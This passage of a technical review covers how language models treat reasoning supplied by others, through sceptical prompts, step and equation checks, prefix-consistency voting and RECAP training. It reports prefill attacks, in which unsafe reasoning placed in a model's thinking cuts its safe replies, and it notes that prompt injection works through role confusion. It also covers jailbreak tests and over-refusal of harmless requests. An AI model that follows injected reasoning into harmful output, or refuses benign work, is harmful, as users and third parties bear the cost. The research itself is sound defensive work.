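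A model can tell from an unfamiliar style that it didn't write a passage, but not whether the passage is right. To return to its own view, it needs an answer it would otherwise give. In mathematics, a model could correct a wrong step written in its own style by redoing the calculation. If it can't do the calculation, it could follow a step even after recognising that the step isn't its own. This may be why Li and Goyal found that distracting text placed inside a model's thinking did about as much harm when it came from other models as when it came from the model itself.

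Improving a model's ability to recognise foreign text would therefore not be enough to make it check supplied steps.

Failing to recognise outside text is also a security problem. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that when a model mistakes outside text for its own reasoning, it trusts that text as it would its own reasoning.

### Presenting supplied steps as someone else's work

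These results favour putting supplied reasoning in a separate message that attributes it to another party and asks the model to check it. A program that passes one model's partial solution to another would therefore use such a message instead of pasting the solution into the second model's thinking.

Tsui found that moving the text into the user's message produced a large gain for models that don't reason before replying. In the printed example, that message didn't ask the model to check the answer, so moving the text can be enough to prompt a correction. Reasoning models have less to gain because their blind spot is already small. Tsui also suggests that passing one model's output to another as outside input might help, but didn't test this.

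A model may not examine a wrong step even when it appears in a user's message, as the closed models in *XYEval* showed. The wrong suggestions there were plausible, whereas many of the errors Tsui used were obvious.

Soffer and colleagues' results suggest that a developer should avoid calling the source a fellow AI or "safety-aligned", since such labels can raise trust without any evidence that the steps are right. A label that presents the source as an outsider can lower trust with just as little basis. A neutral description, such as "a proposed solution from another source", seems safest, but none of these studies compared such wordings on full chains of reasoning.

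Moving the text or changing the label might make models reject good steps along with bad ones. Whether this happens is also unknown, because neither Tsui nor Soffer and colleagues gave models correct solutions from the same sources.

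## Prompts and checks at the time of use

A developer can make a model more careful with supplied reasoning without retraining it. The method that takes the least computation is adding a sentence to the prompt that asks the model to be sceptical. This helps models keep their own right answers, but it also leads them to reject right answers from others. Letting the model reason before it answers and checking the supplied steps both take more computation, but they can produce evidence about which answer is right.

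### Instructions to be sceptical

Hussain and Nielbo measured both effects in 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU (a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge), GPQA (a harder multiple-choice test on science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options). Each prompt contained a question and four scripted answers attributed to other "AI assistants". When all four gave the same wrong answer to a question the models had answered correctly alone, the models switched to it 22.8% of the time on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA.

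The researchers then tried six ways of making the models stand firm:

- Devil's Advocate has one of the four assistants give a different wrong answer, so that the group is no longer unanimous.
- Question Distillation tells the model to focus on the question and the facts, and to ignore how the assistants framed their answers.
- Empowered Persona tells the model that it is a confident, independent expert who doesn't defer to others just because they agree.
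- Reflection asks the model to reconsider the question carefully on its own merits.
- Anchored Reconsideration tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the others are right.
- Reasoning first asks the model to work through the question step by step before deciding.

The last two are Hussain and Nielbo's own, and the other four come from earlier studies. Reasoning first was the only method that let the models write anything before answering. The researchers ran each method once with wrong answers from the assistants and once with right ones. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, from a prompt that contained the assistants' answers but no special instruction.

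| Method | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity | SimpleQA resistance | SimpleQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
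| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Reflection raised resistance the most on all three sets, but on the multiple-choice questions it lowered receptivity by about two points for every point of resistance it added. On SimpleQA, the gain in resistance seems larger than the loss in receptivity, but the gain applies only to the 9.4% of questions that the models answered correctly alone, and the loss applies to the rest.

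Anchored Reconsideration did no better, although Hussain and Nielbo had written it to raise both scores. Devil's Advocate hardly raised resistance, and on MMLU it lowered resistance in 14 of the 23 models. A dissenting assistant helped much more when it gave the right answer, so disagreement alone was apparently not what helped. With the right answer, it cut the share of MMLU answers that models abandoned for the group's answer from 22.8% to 15.3%.

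Appending "Wait" and changing how the prompt labels a source take just as little effort, but the main experiments on them used only wrong answers, so their effect on receptivity to correct answers is unclear.

### Why wording trades one error for the other

Across the five methods that demand an immediate answer and the prompt with no instruction, average resistance falls in a nearly straight line as average receptivity rises. The line accounts for 80% to 90% of the variation in resistance, depending on the question set. On MMLU, each one-point drop in receptivity comes with a gain of about half a point in resistance. The slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other sets, so averaging over very different models doesn't explain the pattern.

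A model that must answer immediately has only its own leaning and the assistants' answer to go on, so it cannot tell whether the four assistants are right or wrong. An instruction can make the model favor its own answer, but the model will then do so even when the assistants are right, because the instruction contains no evidence about which answer is correct.

The same trade-off appears without any special instruction. On average, the models kept 74.9% of their correct answers on MMLU, 41.1% on GPQA and only 17.8% on SimpleQA. They accepted correct answers from the group more often on the harder sets, 59.6% of the time on MMLU, 70.0% on GPQA and 94.3% on SimpleQA. Yielding more on harder questions is partly sensible, since a model that can't work out the answer has little reason to keep its guess when four others disagree. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that up to 57% of the correct GPQA answers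 could be lucky guesses.

The points don't lie exactly on the line. On MMLU, Question Distillation is about two points above it, and gains slightly more resistance than Anchored Reconsideration while losing about half as much receptivity. Wording may therefore affect how much receptivity is lost for a given gain in resistance. Hussain and Nielbo tried only one wording of each method, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is.

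*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found the same tradeoff with a different procedure. Asking models to reflect before revising their answers reduced changes from right to wrong, but also changes from wrong to right. The paper recommends having the model look for concrete evidence for and against each answer before it revises, for instance by checking the options one by one.

### Reasoning before answering

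Reasoning first can supply such evidence. Hussain and Nielbo gave the models up to 2,048 tokens to work through each question after reading the assistants' answers. On MMLU as a whole, receptivity and resistance both rose slightly, though neither change was statistically reliable. Resistance reached 77.5% with reasoning first, compared with the roughly 74.2% predicted by the line for immediate answers at the same receptivity.

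The gain came from questions whose answers a model can work out. In the 20 MMLU subjects that Hussain and Nielbo call derivable, such as mathematics, physics, formal logic and accounting, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In the 37 subjects that mostly require recall, such as history and law, neither score changed reliably.

Reasoning first didn't avoid the trade-off on the other two sets, SimpleQA and GPQA. SimpleQA answers can't be derived by reasoning. Although many GPQA answers can be, the models answered only 36.9% of GPQA questions correctly on their own, and a wrong derivation gives no evidence for the right answer.

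The researchers divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, which makes it easier to find a difference by chance. They tried to rule this out by giving their written rule to someone who knew nothing about the study, and that person classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The difference also appeared in each half of the subjects. The size of the receptivity gain is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

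Some of that gain may come from reasoning alone, not from accepting help. Suppose a model answers 12 to the apple problem when it has to reply at once, but 8 when it can write out the sum. If it then reasons after seeing four assistants answer 8, the study counts its new answer as an accepted correction, although it might have reached 8 without them. The study has no condition in which models reason without seeing the assistants' answers, so it can't separate the two effects. A user gets the right answer either way, but this weakens the evidence that reasoning helps a model judge what it is given.

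The supplied answers were also mostly bare assertions, such as "I believe it is A." In one condition, the assistants added that their answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which contains nothing to check. The researchers didn't test the six methods in that condition. The trade-off could be larger or smaller for full chains of reasoning.

Hussain and Nielbo recommend that a model derive its own answer before it sees anyone else's, where the task allows it. This is sensible, because an answer that a model has already read can steer its reasoning. But they didn't test this approach, since their models always saw the other answers first. The model also still has to decide what to do when its own answer and the supplied one disagree.

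Reasoning alone isn't a dependable safeguard. Soffer and colleagues found that it halved conformity to a wrong majority, but they didn't test a correct one. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* tested both and found that chain-of-thought reasoning made models less likely to follow a group that was entirely wrong, but also less likely to accept corrections.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested how models respond to messages from other models that contain naturally occurring errors. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, reasoning step by step made two of four models slightly less likely to give up a correct answer and the other two more likely. None of these changes was statistically reliable. On another question set, the model that improved most still gave up nearly half of the answers it would have got right alone. Two people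 read 60 of the reasoning traces in which the stronger models followed a wrong message, and agreed in almost every case that the model had cited the relevant evidence but followed the message anyway.

A more direct approach is to ask the model to check first. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) proposes giving the model a possible answer and having it verify that answer before solving the problem step by step. The answer can be random because the method relies on checking, not on information in the answer. A supplied solution could replace the random answer. This should work best when checking is easier than solving, such as when the model can substitute a number back into an equation. It adds little if the model can't complete the check.

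### Checking one step at a time

A system can also check the supplied steps. The simplest way is to show a model the whole chain of reasoning and ask whether it is correct, but in 2023 this hardly worked. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, on equal numbers of sound and faulty chains from six sets of problems. The model approved 97% of the sound chains but recognised only 7% of the faulty ones. Its overall accuracy was 52%, close to the 50% it would have scored by approving every chain.

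Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant text was distracting the model, so they had it write its reasoning in steps that were easy to separate. The model first writes a numbered list of the facts in the question. It then numbers each reasoning step and cites the facts or earlier steps that the step depends on, called its premises. In the apple problem, the sum would cite "she has 5 apples" and "she gets 3 more". To check a step, the model receives only that step and its premises, and replies "yes" or "no". A chain of reasoning passes only if every step does.

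This raised the accuracy of the checks from 52% to 69%. The model now recognised 54% of the faulty chains, but the share of sound chains it approved fell to 85%. It did best on grade-school mathematics, with 84% overall accuracy. Accuracy did not improve on a task that required joining the last letters of several words, perhaps because each step there depends on all the steps before it. Showing the model only the necessary premises wasn't enough on its own. Accuracy was 53% when the prompt had no worked example of a check, and 57% when it had an example but included all the premises.

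If 20 of 100 supplied chains are faulty, such a check passes about 68 of the 80 sound ones and 9 of the 20 faulty ones. The share of faulty chains therefore falls from 20% overall to 12% among those that pass. But 12 of the 23 chains it rejects are sound, so a system that discards every rejected chain loses more sound chains than faulty ones.

Ling and colleagues also used the checks to choose final answers. They had the model write ten chains for each problem, then checked every step three times and took the majority result. Only the chains that passed could vote on the answer. With five steps per chain, this takes 150 checks per problem. Final accuracy was slightly lower than with a plain vote among all ten chains, partly because the check removed some chains that had faulty reasoning but correct answers. In one of these, the model correctly calculated April's rainfall from March's but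 cited only one of the two facts it used.

The method also missed errors of interpretation. In another problem, someone with 10 quarters and 17 pennies receives more pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has. The model converted the quarters into pennies, treating "pennies" as an amount of money. Each later step followed correctly from that reading, so the check found no error.

GPT-3.5-turbo is out of date, and newer models check reasoning better, though o3 was still much weaker at word sorting than at arithmetic. The idea of checking each step against its own premises is still in use. Supplied reasoning seldom has numbered premises, so later methods identify them after the reasoning is written. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) identifies the premises of each step in an ordinary chain, and introduces the term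 "accumulation error" for a step that is correct in itself but rests on a faulty one. In the apple problem, "5 + 7 = 12" is an accumulation error. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing faulty reasoning, uses GPT-5 to find the smallest set of premises for each step.

*VeriCoT* (2025) translates each reasoning step into a logical formula and tests whether the formula follows from earlier statements or contradicts them. If it does neither, a language model proposes missing premises from the question, a supporting document or common sense, and the method keeps only those consistent with the earlier statements. The logical test is exact, but a language model also does the translation, and it can make mistakes both there and in proposing premises.

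Prompted checks remain weak in small open-weight models. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) had models label each step of a reasoning chain as true or false. With the best of four prompting methods, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's labels were 69% correct on artificial logic problems and 70% correct on grade-school mathematics. The researchers then replaced the prompt with a search that starts from a rough set of labels, flips one at a time, and tends to keep a flip if the model assigns a higher joint probability to the new labels and the correct final answer. With the search, the same model's labels were 95% correct in logic and 75% correct in mathematics.

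This search requires the correct answer, which nobody has when the model is in use, so Kim and colleagues use the search's labels to train a model that can judge steps without the answer. Trained methods of this kind can also require little extra computation. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) reports gains of 5.4 to 10.1 points while using 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens.

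### Letting a program check the equations

An ordinary program can check some of the equations in supplied reasoning with less computation than a language model needs. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a system that reads a model's output as it appears and picks out each finished equation. Algebra software then calculates both sides, substituting sample values for any variables. If the two sides differ, the system deletes whatever the model wrote after the equation and adds a sentence beginning with "Wait", which gives the two mismatched values and an instruction to redo the step. The added sentence does not include the correct result, and the system interrupts at most three times per problem.

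The researchers tested three open-weight models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, five times each.

| Model | Correct without the checker (%) | Correct with it (%) | Answers interrupted at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4 | 68.0 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2 | 48.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4 | 24.8 | 21.8 |

The models wrote only 6% to 7% more tokens, and each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Accuracy rose reliably, by 6 to 10 points, on answers in which the checker found a mismatch, and stayed the same on the others. For the strongest model, most of the gain came from problems it had solved only some of the time without the checker.

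This is a different kind of evidence from the sceptical instructions, because the warning appears only when something seems wrong, and steps that pass are left unchanged. But the checker tests only whether each equation is correct on its own. It would accept "5 + 7 = 12" in the apple problem, because the sum is right even though the 7 is wrong. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss misreadings, poor strategies and errors in ordinary prose.

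The check could also raise false alarms. The system is designed to skip equations to be solved, for example by ignoring those with different variables on the two sides. An equation such as x² = x + 2 has the same variable on both sides and is false for most values of x, so it would apparently fail the check even when it belongs in the solution. The overall gains show that false alarms didn't outweigh the benefit on these problems, but they might on others.

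The experiment covered equations the models had just written themselves. A developer could also run the software on a supplied solution before the model reads it. This would be simpler because the text is already complete, but models may respond differently to a warning about someone else's work.

### Regenerating from partway through

Where no program can check the steps, a system can test whether the answer is stable. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, found that when a model has to rewrite the last part of its reasoning, it returns to a right answer more often than to a wrong one. They used this to improve majority voting, in which a model solves a problem many times and the most common answer wins:

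1. The model writes several complete chains for the problem, each ending in an answer.
2. The system cuts each chain after 75% of its tokens.
3. The model continues once from each cut and gives a new answer.
4. If the old and new answers match, that answer gets one full vote. If they differ, each gets a smaller vote, which is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 depending on the version.
5. The answer with the highest total wins.

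The table shows how often, in percent, five open-weight reasoning models returned to their first answer on difficult science problems (FrontierScience-Olympiad) and competition mathematics (AIME 2025). It covers only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

| Model | Science, first answer right | Science, first answer wrong | Mathematics, first answer right | Mathematics, first answer wrong |
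|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 22.3 | 95.5 | 61.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4 | 14.0 | 87.8 | 42.6 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9 | 24.7 | 74.7 | 38.2 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0 | 37.5 | 69.5 | 43.2 |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.4 | 26.0 | 77.3 | 26.1 |

The difference lets the vote succeed even when most chains are wrong. Suppose that only two answers are possible. Whenever a chain's old and new answers differ, each answer gets the same small vote, and these votes cancel out. Only the repeated answers matter. Let p be the share of chains that are right at first, R the rate at which right answers repeat, and W the rate at which wrong ones do. With enough chains, the right answer wins if

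p × R > (1 − p) × W,

which is the same as p > W / (R + W). With GPT-OSS-120B's average rates on the science problems, the threshold is about 25%, whereas an ordinary majority vote needs more than 50%. Real problems have more than two possible answers, and the rates vary from problem to problem, so this is only a guide.

Each chain uses about a quarter more tokens than in ordinary voting, because the model writes the last quarter twice, but the system needs far fewer chains. The version with 1/8 votes used 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting in the median case, and 21 times fewer in the best, to get 99% of the improvement that ordinary voting eventually gives over a single chain. The best case was GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, where accuracy was 33.8% with a single chain and levelled off at 50.0% with ordinary voting. Ordinary voting needed about 2.5 million tokens per problem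 to get close to that level, while the new method needed roughly 120,000.

Weighted voting can also exceed the highest accuracy that ordinary voting reaches. Ministral3-14B levelled off at 57.6% on AIME 2025 with ordinary voting, but reached 61.6% with a weighted vote and a budget of 5 million tokens. The method helps little when single chains are already reliable. Nemotron3-30B scored 90.2% on AIME 2025 with one chain and 96.7% with ordinary voting, and the weighted vote needed more tokens than ordinary voting to reach 96.7%.

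The method uses less computation than voting, but it still adds a lot for someone who would otherwise run the model once. It also measures stability rather than correctness, and GPT-OSS-120B returned to 61.7% of its wrong answers in mathematics. Supplied reasoning makes this weakness worse. If "she buys 7 more" comes before the cut in every chain, every continuation starts from it. A model that builds on the error will keep answering 12, and that answer will receive full votes. A developer could instead cut just before the supplied step and check whether the model still gives the same answer without it, but Iwase and colleagues tested only chains that the models had written themselves.

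### Choosing between them

| Option | What it needs | Extra cost | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical instruction | Control of the prompt | A sentence | Lower accuracy when the supplied steps are right, which a test with only wrong steps misses |
| Reasoning first | A problem the model can solve | The length of a solution | Reasoning that cites the right evidence and then adopts the supplied answer |
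| Equation check by a program | Equations in the text, and control over generation for live checks | 6% to 7% more tokens in Elimelech and colleagues' tests | No warning about a misread figure, or warnings about valid equations |
| Step-by-step check by a model | A capable checker, and premises for each step | At least one call per step | Sound steps rejected, or a shared misreading passed throughout |
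| Prefix consistency | Many chains, and a model that can continue from a cut one | Many complete solutions, each about a quarter longer | A wrong answer that returns every time and wins the vote |

Prefix consistency and live equation checks require the developer to stop a model and make it continue from edited text, which is easy with open-weight models but not with closed ones that don't accept prefills. Giving instructions, having the model reason first and checking a finished solution can be used with any model, although the evidence for them here comes mostly from open-weight or old models.

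The likely type of error should guide the rest of the choice. For slips in algebra or arithmetic, a program is cheap to run and leaves correct steps alone. If the likely error is a figure copied wrongly from the question, the developer should check each step against its premises, since the later arithmetic may all be correct. If the model can usually solve the problem itself, the developer can have it do so before it sees the supplied steps, then spend money on checking only where the two answers differ. Developers should recheck rejected reasoning before discarding it, because many rejected chains may be sound.

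If the model can't work out the answer to a question and no program can check it, a prompt can still tell the model to be sceptical of the reasoning it is given, but this only trades accepting wrong reasoning for rejecting correct reasoning. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the model or its source is right more often.

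## Training models to override or reject wrong steps

Prompts don't change a model's abilities, so they mostly affect how readily it defers to supplied reasoning. Training can improve its judgement of supplied steps, but the usual methods give it little practice at this. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers exposes a model only to the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself, and it almost never has to continue from a flawed start that someone else wrote.

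Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting weakness in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. After ordinary reinforcement learning, an open-weight 8-billion-parameter model gave safe replies to 97% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers put the opening of another model's unsafe reasoning into its thinking, the figure fell to 79%.

A reward for final answers also gives a model no reason to keep its written steps sound. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained models to estimate the chance of winning after each of several possible chess moves and then choose one. After supervised fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model chose its highest-rated move in 98% of positions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good moves raised the rate at which the model found the best move from 22% to 54%, but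 the model then chose its highest-rated move only 31% of the time. A wrong estimate planted in this model's analysis might do little damage, but only because its choice no longer depended much on the analysis.

The researchers largely solved this problem by also rewarding intermediate claims that a program could check. Consistency returned to 98% with no loss of accuracy. The same change raised the share of correct arithmetic steps from 66% to 91% in a very small model doing grade-school mathematics. The method requires steps that programs can check and a model that writes its claims in a fixed format. The experiments tested the models' own steps, so they don't show how such a model would treat steps supplied by someone else.

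### How far 200 words can move a model

Peng and colleagues first tested how strongly the opening of a model's reasoning affects the safety of its final reply. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from either the least safe or the safest of five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, placed them at the start of another model's thinking, and let it continue. They used 313 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge each reply. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

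| Model | No prefill | Opening by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Opening by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

On average, the unsafe model's opening lowered the other four distilled models' scores by 36.4% in relative terms (about 21 percentage points), and the safest model's opening raised the other four models' scores by 91.7% (about 20 points). The 91.7% is so large mainly because the smallest model's score more than tripled from a very low start.

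Qwen3-4B was safer than either source, and the openings from both made it less safe. A model that follows whatever reasoning it is given improves if the source is better than it is, but gets worse if the source is worse, even when that source is the best of its group.

The same thing happened in mathematics. On a set of 500 competition problems, openings from the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered the larger models' accuracy by 1 to 7 points, while openings from the 32-billion-parameter model brought all five models to between 91% and 92%. The 1.5-billion model solves 78% of these problems alone, so most of its openings were probably sound, although Peng and colleagues describe its reasoning as flawed. The experiment may therefore understate the harm from a wrong opening.

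### How RECAP works

Peng and colleagues then used misleading openings as training material. They call the method RECAP, short for Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling. "Counter-aligned" means that the opening points away from the behaviour the developers want. The procedure, as they describe it in their revision of August 2026, goes as follows:

1. A model with weak safety training writes five chains of reasoning for each harmful request, and a safety classifier helps select an unsafe one. For harmless requests, an over-cautious version of the same model writes reasoning that leads to a refusal.
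2. The researchers cut these chains to 500 words and place them at the start of the trained model's thinking. They do this for half of the harmful and harmless requests and leave the other half without a prefill.
3. The model continues each request 16 times, finishing its thinking and writing a reply.
4. Automatic judges score only the final reply. A reply to a harmful request scores well if it is safe, and a reply to a harmless request scores well if it helps.
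5. The training algorithm makes the better continuations more likely and the worse ones less likely.

To earn a high reward after a misleading opening, the model has to abandon the opening's line of reasoning. In one example, a user makes a harmless request for ways to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The model is given an opening that argues for refusing the request as unsafe. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning went on to refuse, while the RECAP model listed ways to stop the program.

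RECAP uses an existing algorithm called DAPO, which compares the continuations of one request with each other. If continuation i earns the reward R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Suppose that 12 of 16 continuations earn 1 and the other four earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure −1.73. For each token t, the algorithm also computes a ratio r_{i,t}, which is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises the average over all requests of

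(1 / N) × Σ_i Σ_{t ≥ t₀} min(r_{i,t} × A_i, clip(r_{i,t}) × A_i).

Here N is the number of tokens in the sum, and "clip" keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.28 so that a single batch can't change the model too much. RECAP changes only the starting point of the sum, t₀, which is 1 without a prefill and ℓ + 1 with a prefill of ℓ tokens. The sum therefore excludes the prefilled tokens, so the model is not trained to produce or avoid an opening it did not write.

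DAPO drops a request when all 16 continuations do badly or all do well, because equal results give it nothing to compare. This is probably another reason misleading openings help. A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request can learn little from more of them, but an unsafe opening makes some of its continuations fail again.

The training set contained only 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems, which never had a prefill. Training made one pass through the set.

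### What RECAP changed

Peng and colleagues trained two open-weight models and compared RECAP with supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DAPO on the same data. The first four columns of results give the percentage of safe replies, and the last two give the percentage of helpful replies to harmless requests. Jailbreaks are requests that hide a harmful purpose, for example behind role play. All scores are averages over three runs.

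| Model and training | Harmful requests | Harmful requests with unsafe opening | Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Jailbreaks (Fortress) | Harmless requests (XSTest) | Harmless requests (Fortress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, original | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 60.8 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 73.5 | 57.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Llama-8B, DAPO | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 68.9 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
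| Llama-8B, RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 86.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Qwen-14B, original | 68.7 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 57.9 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen-14B, fine-tuning | 85.4 | 59.1 | 70.0 | 74.5 | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen-14B, DAPO | 99.0 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 67.9 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| Qwen-14B, RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 80.2 | 96.8 | 97.6 |

Relative to DAPO alone, RECAP raised the average score by 12.3% (about 10 percentage points) on direct harmful requests, 21.0% (about 15 points) on jailbreaks and 7.8% (about 6 points) on harmless requests. Nearly all of the gain on direct requests comes from the test with unsafe openings, because DAPO had already brought both models close to 100% on the test without them.

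The jailbreak results are better evidence that the training taught something general. Those requests contained no prefill, so a model that had only learned to distrust inserted text would not have improved on them. Human ratings also support the gains measured by the automatic judge. Three people scored 250 of the replies and rated 92.8% of RECAP's and 82.0% of DAPO's as safe.

The models got these results without writing much more, and their accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems stayed about the same or rose slightly. Peng and colleagues leave training against wrong mathematical steps to future work. They point out that choosing the openings is harder in mathematics because many different routes can lead to a right or a wrong answer.

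On jailbreaks without a prefill, the RECAP model stopped to reflect in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the DAPO model. After an unsafe opening, the RECAP model first reflected at various points in its own reasoning, and only 31% of the time in the first quarter, so it was not just reacting to the end of the inserted text. Reflection can still be superficial. Yang and colleagues found that models kept pausing to recheck the wrong problem.

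In some of RECAP's successes, the model also bypasses the flawed reasoning without saying it is wrong, as models sometimes do with wrong steps. In the Python example, the model never called the refusal a mistake. It said it would give no instructions, then offered "alternative solutions" that were instructions. In an example with a harmful request, however, it openly objected to where the reasoning was going.

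RECAP kept a clear advantage over DAPO against attackers who adapted to it by repeatedly trying to override the model's reasoning, and against several kinds of jailbreak not seen in training.

Openings from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters trained Qwen3-4B about as well as openings from the 7-billion-parameter model, with all scores within one point. Changing the form of the reward had a larger effect. Replacing the safety classifier's graded score with a simple verdict of safe or unsafe lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's jailbreak scores by 7 to 9 points, though they remained above DAPO's.

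Backtracking, an earlier method, teaches a model to write a special token and restart its reply. In a comparison with RECAP, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with Backtracking gave safe replies 67.5% of the time after an unsafe opening, a lower rate than with DAPO alone.

### How many openings to use, and how long

In a smaller experiment, Peng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the 2,000 harmful and harmless requests, varying the share of harmful requests that came with an opening from a quarter to all of them. Harmless requests never came with one. Every share made the model safer than DAPO did, but the benefit rose and then fell as the share grew. When every harmful request came with an unsafe opening, the model had no practice at starting safely on its own. Larger shares also made it less helpful on harmless requests.

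The length of the opening had a similar effect. Lengthening it from 100 to 500 words generally improved safety without reducing helpfulness, but both safety and helpfulness declined at 700 words. The researchers chose to add 500-word openings to half of the requests. A developer can adjust the proportion and length to change how readily a model follows supplied reasoning, though the best values may differ for other models and tasks.

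Whether the opening reasoning was safe or unsafe mattered most. When the researchers put safe reasoning before the harmful requests, the trained model ended up less safe than one trained with DAPO alone. It could earn the reward by following the opening, so it learned less about producing safe reasoning itself. A developer who trains a model only on good partial solutions may run into the same problem.

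### Why the openings must be wrong in both directions

If every opening in training were unsafe, a model could earn the full reward by refusing whenever it saw an opening. It would pass every safety test but be useless for ordinary work. Including openings that argue for refusing a harmless request makes this strategy fail.

Training on harmless requests without such openings may not be enough to keep a model helpful. The 8-billion-parameter model's helpfulness on XSTest fell from 90.4% to 78.0% after DAPO training on the same 1,000 harmless requests. With misleading openings of both kinds, its helpfulness was 91.9%. The larger model didn't have this problem under DAPO, so it had less to gain.

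Yet every opening in RECAP's training is wrong. Using both kinds prevents a model from succeeding by always refusing, but a model that did the opposite of whatever the opening proposed would still earn the full reward on every prefilled request, even though it would also reject every correct opening. Models probably don't learn a rule this crude, because judging the request itself works with or without an opening. But the prefilled tests of the trained models used only misleading openings, so they don't measure whether the models became worse at accepting good ones.

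The missing test would put safe reasoning before harmful requests and helpful reasoning before harmless ones. A developer could also mix such openings into training. As long as the model follows them successfully, all its continuations earn high rewards and DAPO drops the request. If the model starts to reject good openings, some continuations fail and training can correct it. Peng and colleagues tested good openings only as a replacement for bad ones, so it isn't known how well a mixture would work.

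### What ordinary reinforcement learning achieves

Reinforcement learning can improve recovery even without adding misleading text to the training problems. Li and Goyal showed this with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate AM-Thinking-32B, which did very badly in their test of recovery from distractions. Imitation stopped improving the models after about 400 training steps. They then switched to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with no distractions added.

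Recovery rose by between 15.3% and 28.9%, apparently meaning percentage points, and the student models caught up with others that had imitated better teachers. Their ordinary test scores rose by only 5.4% to 7.6%. Guidability, the ability to build on correct help, rose by 8.3% to 8.7%, so learning to abandon wrong reasoning didn't weaken it.

Li and Goyal suggest that imitation gives a model only examples of successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning also produces failed attempts and rewards the model for recovering from them. They didn't test this explanation.

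Their results for published models also allow a comparison between R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and two models that other developers made from it by reinforcement learning in mathematics, DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B. All figures are percentages on the questions that the tested models shared.

| Model | Recovery, mathematics | Recovery, coding | Guidability, mathematics | Guidability, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
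| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.6 | 40.6 | 3.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 82.4 | 65.1 | 4.1 | 23.2 |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 88.0 | 74.6 | 3.4 | 20.9 |

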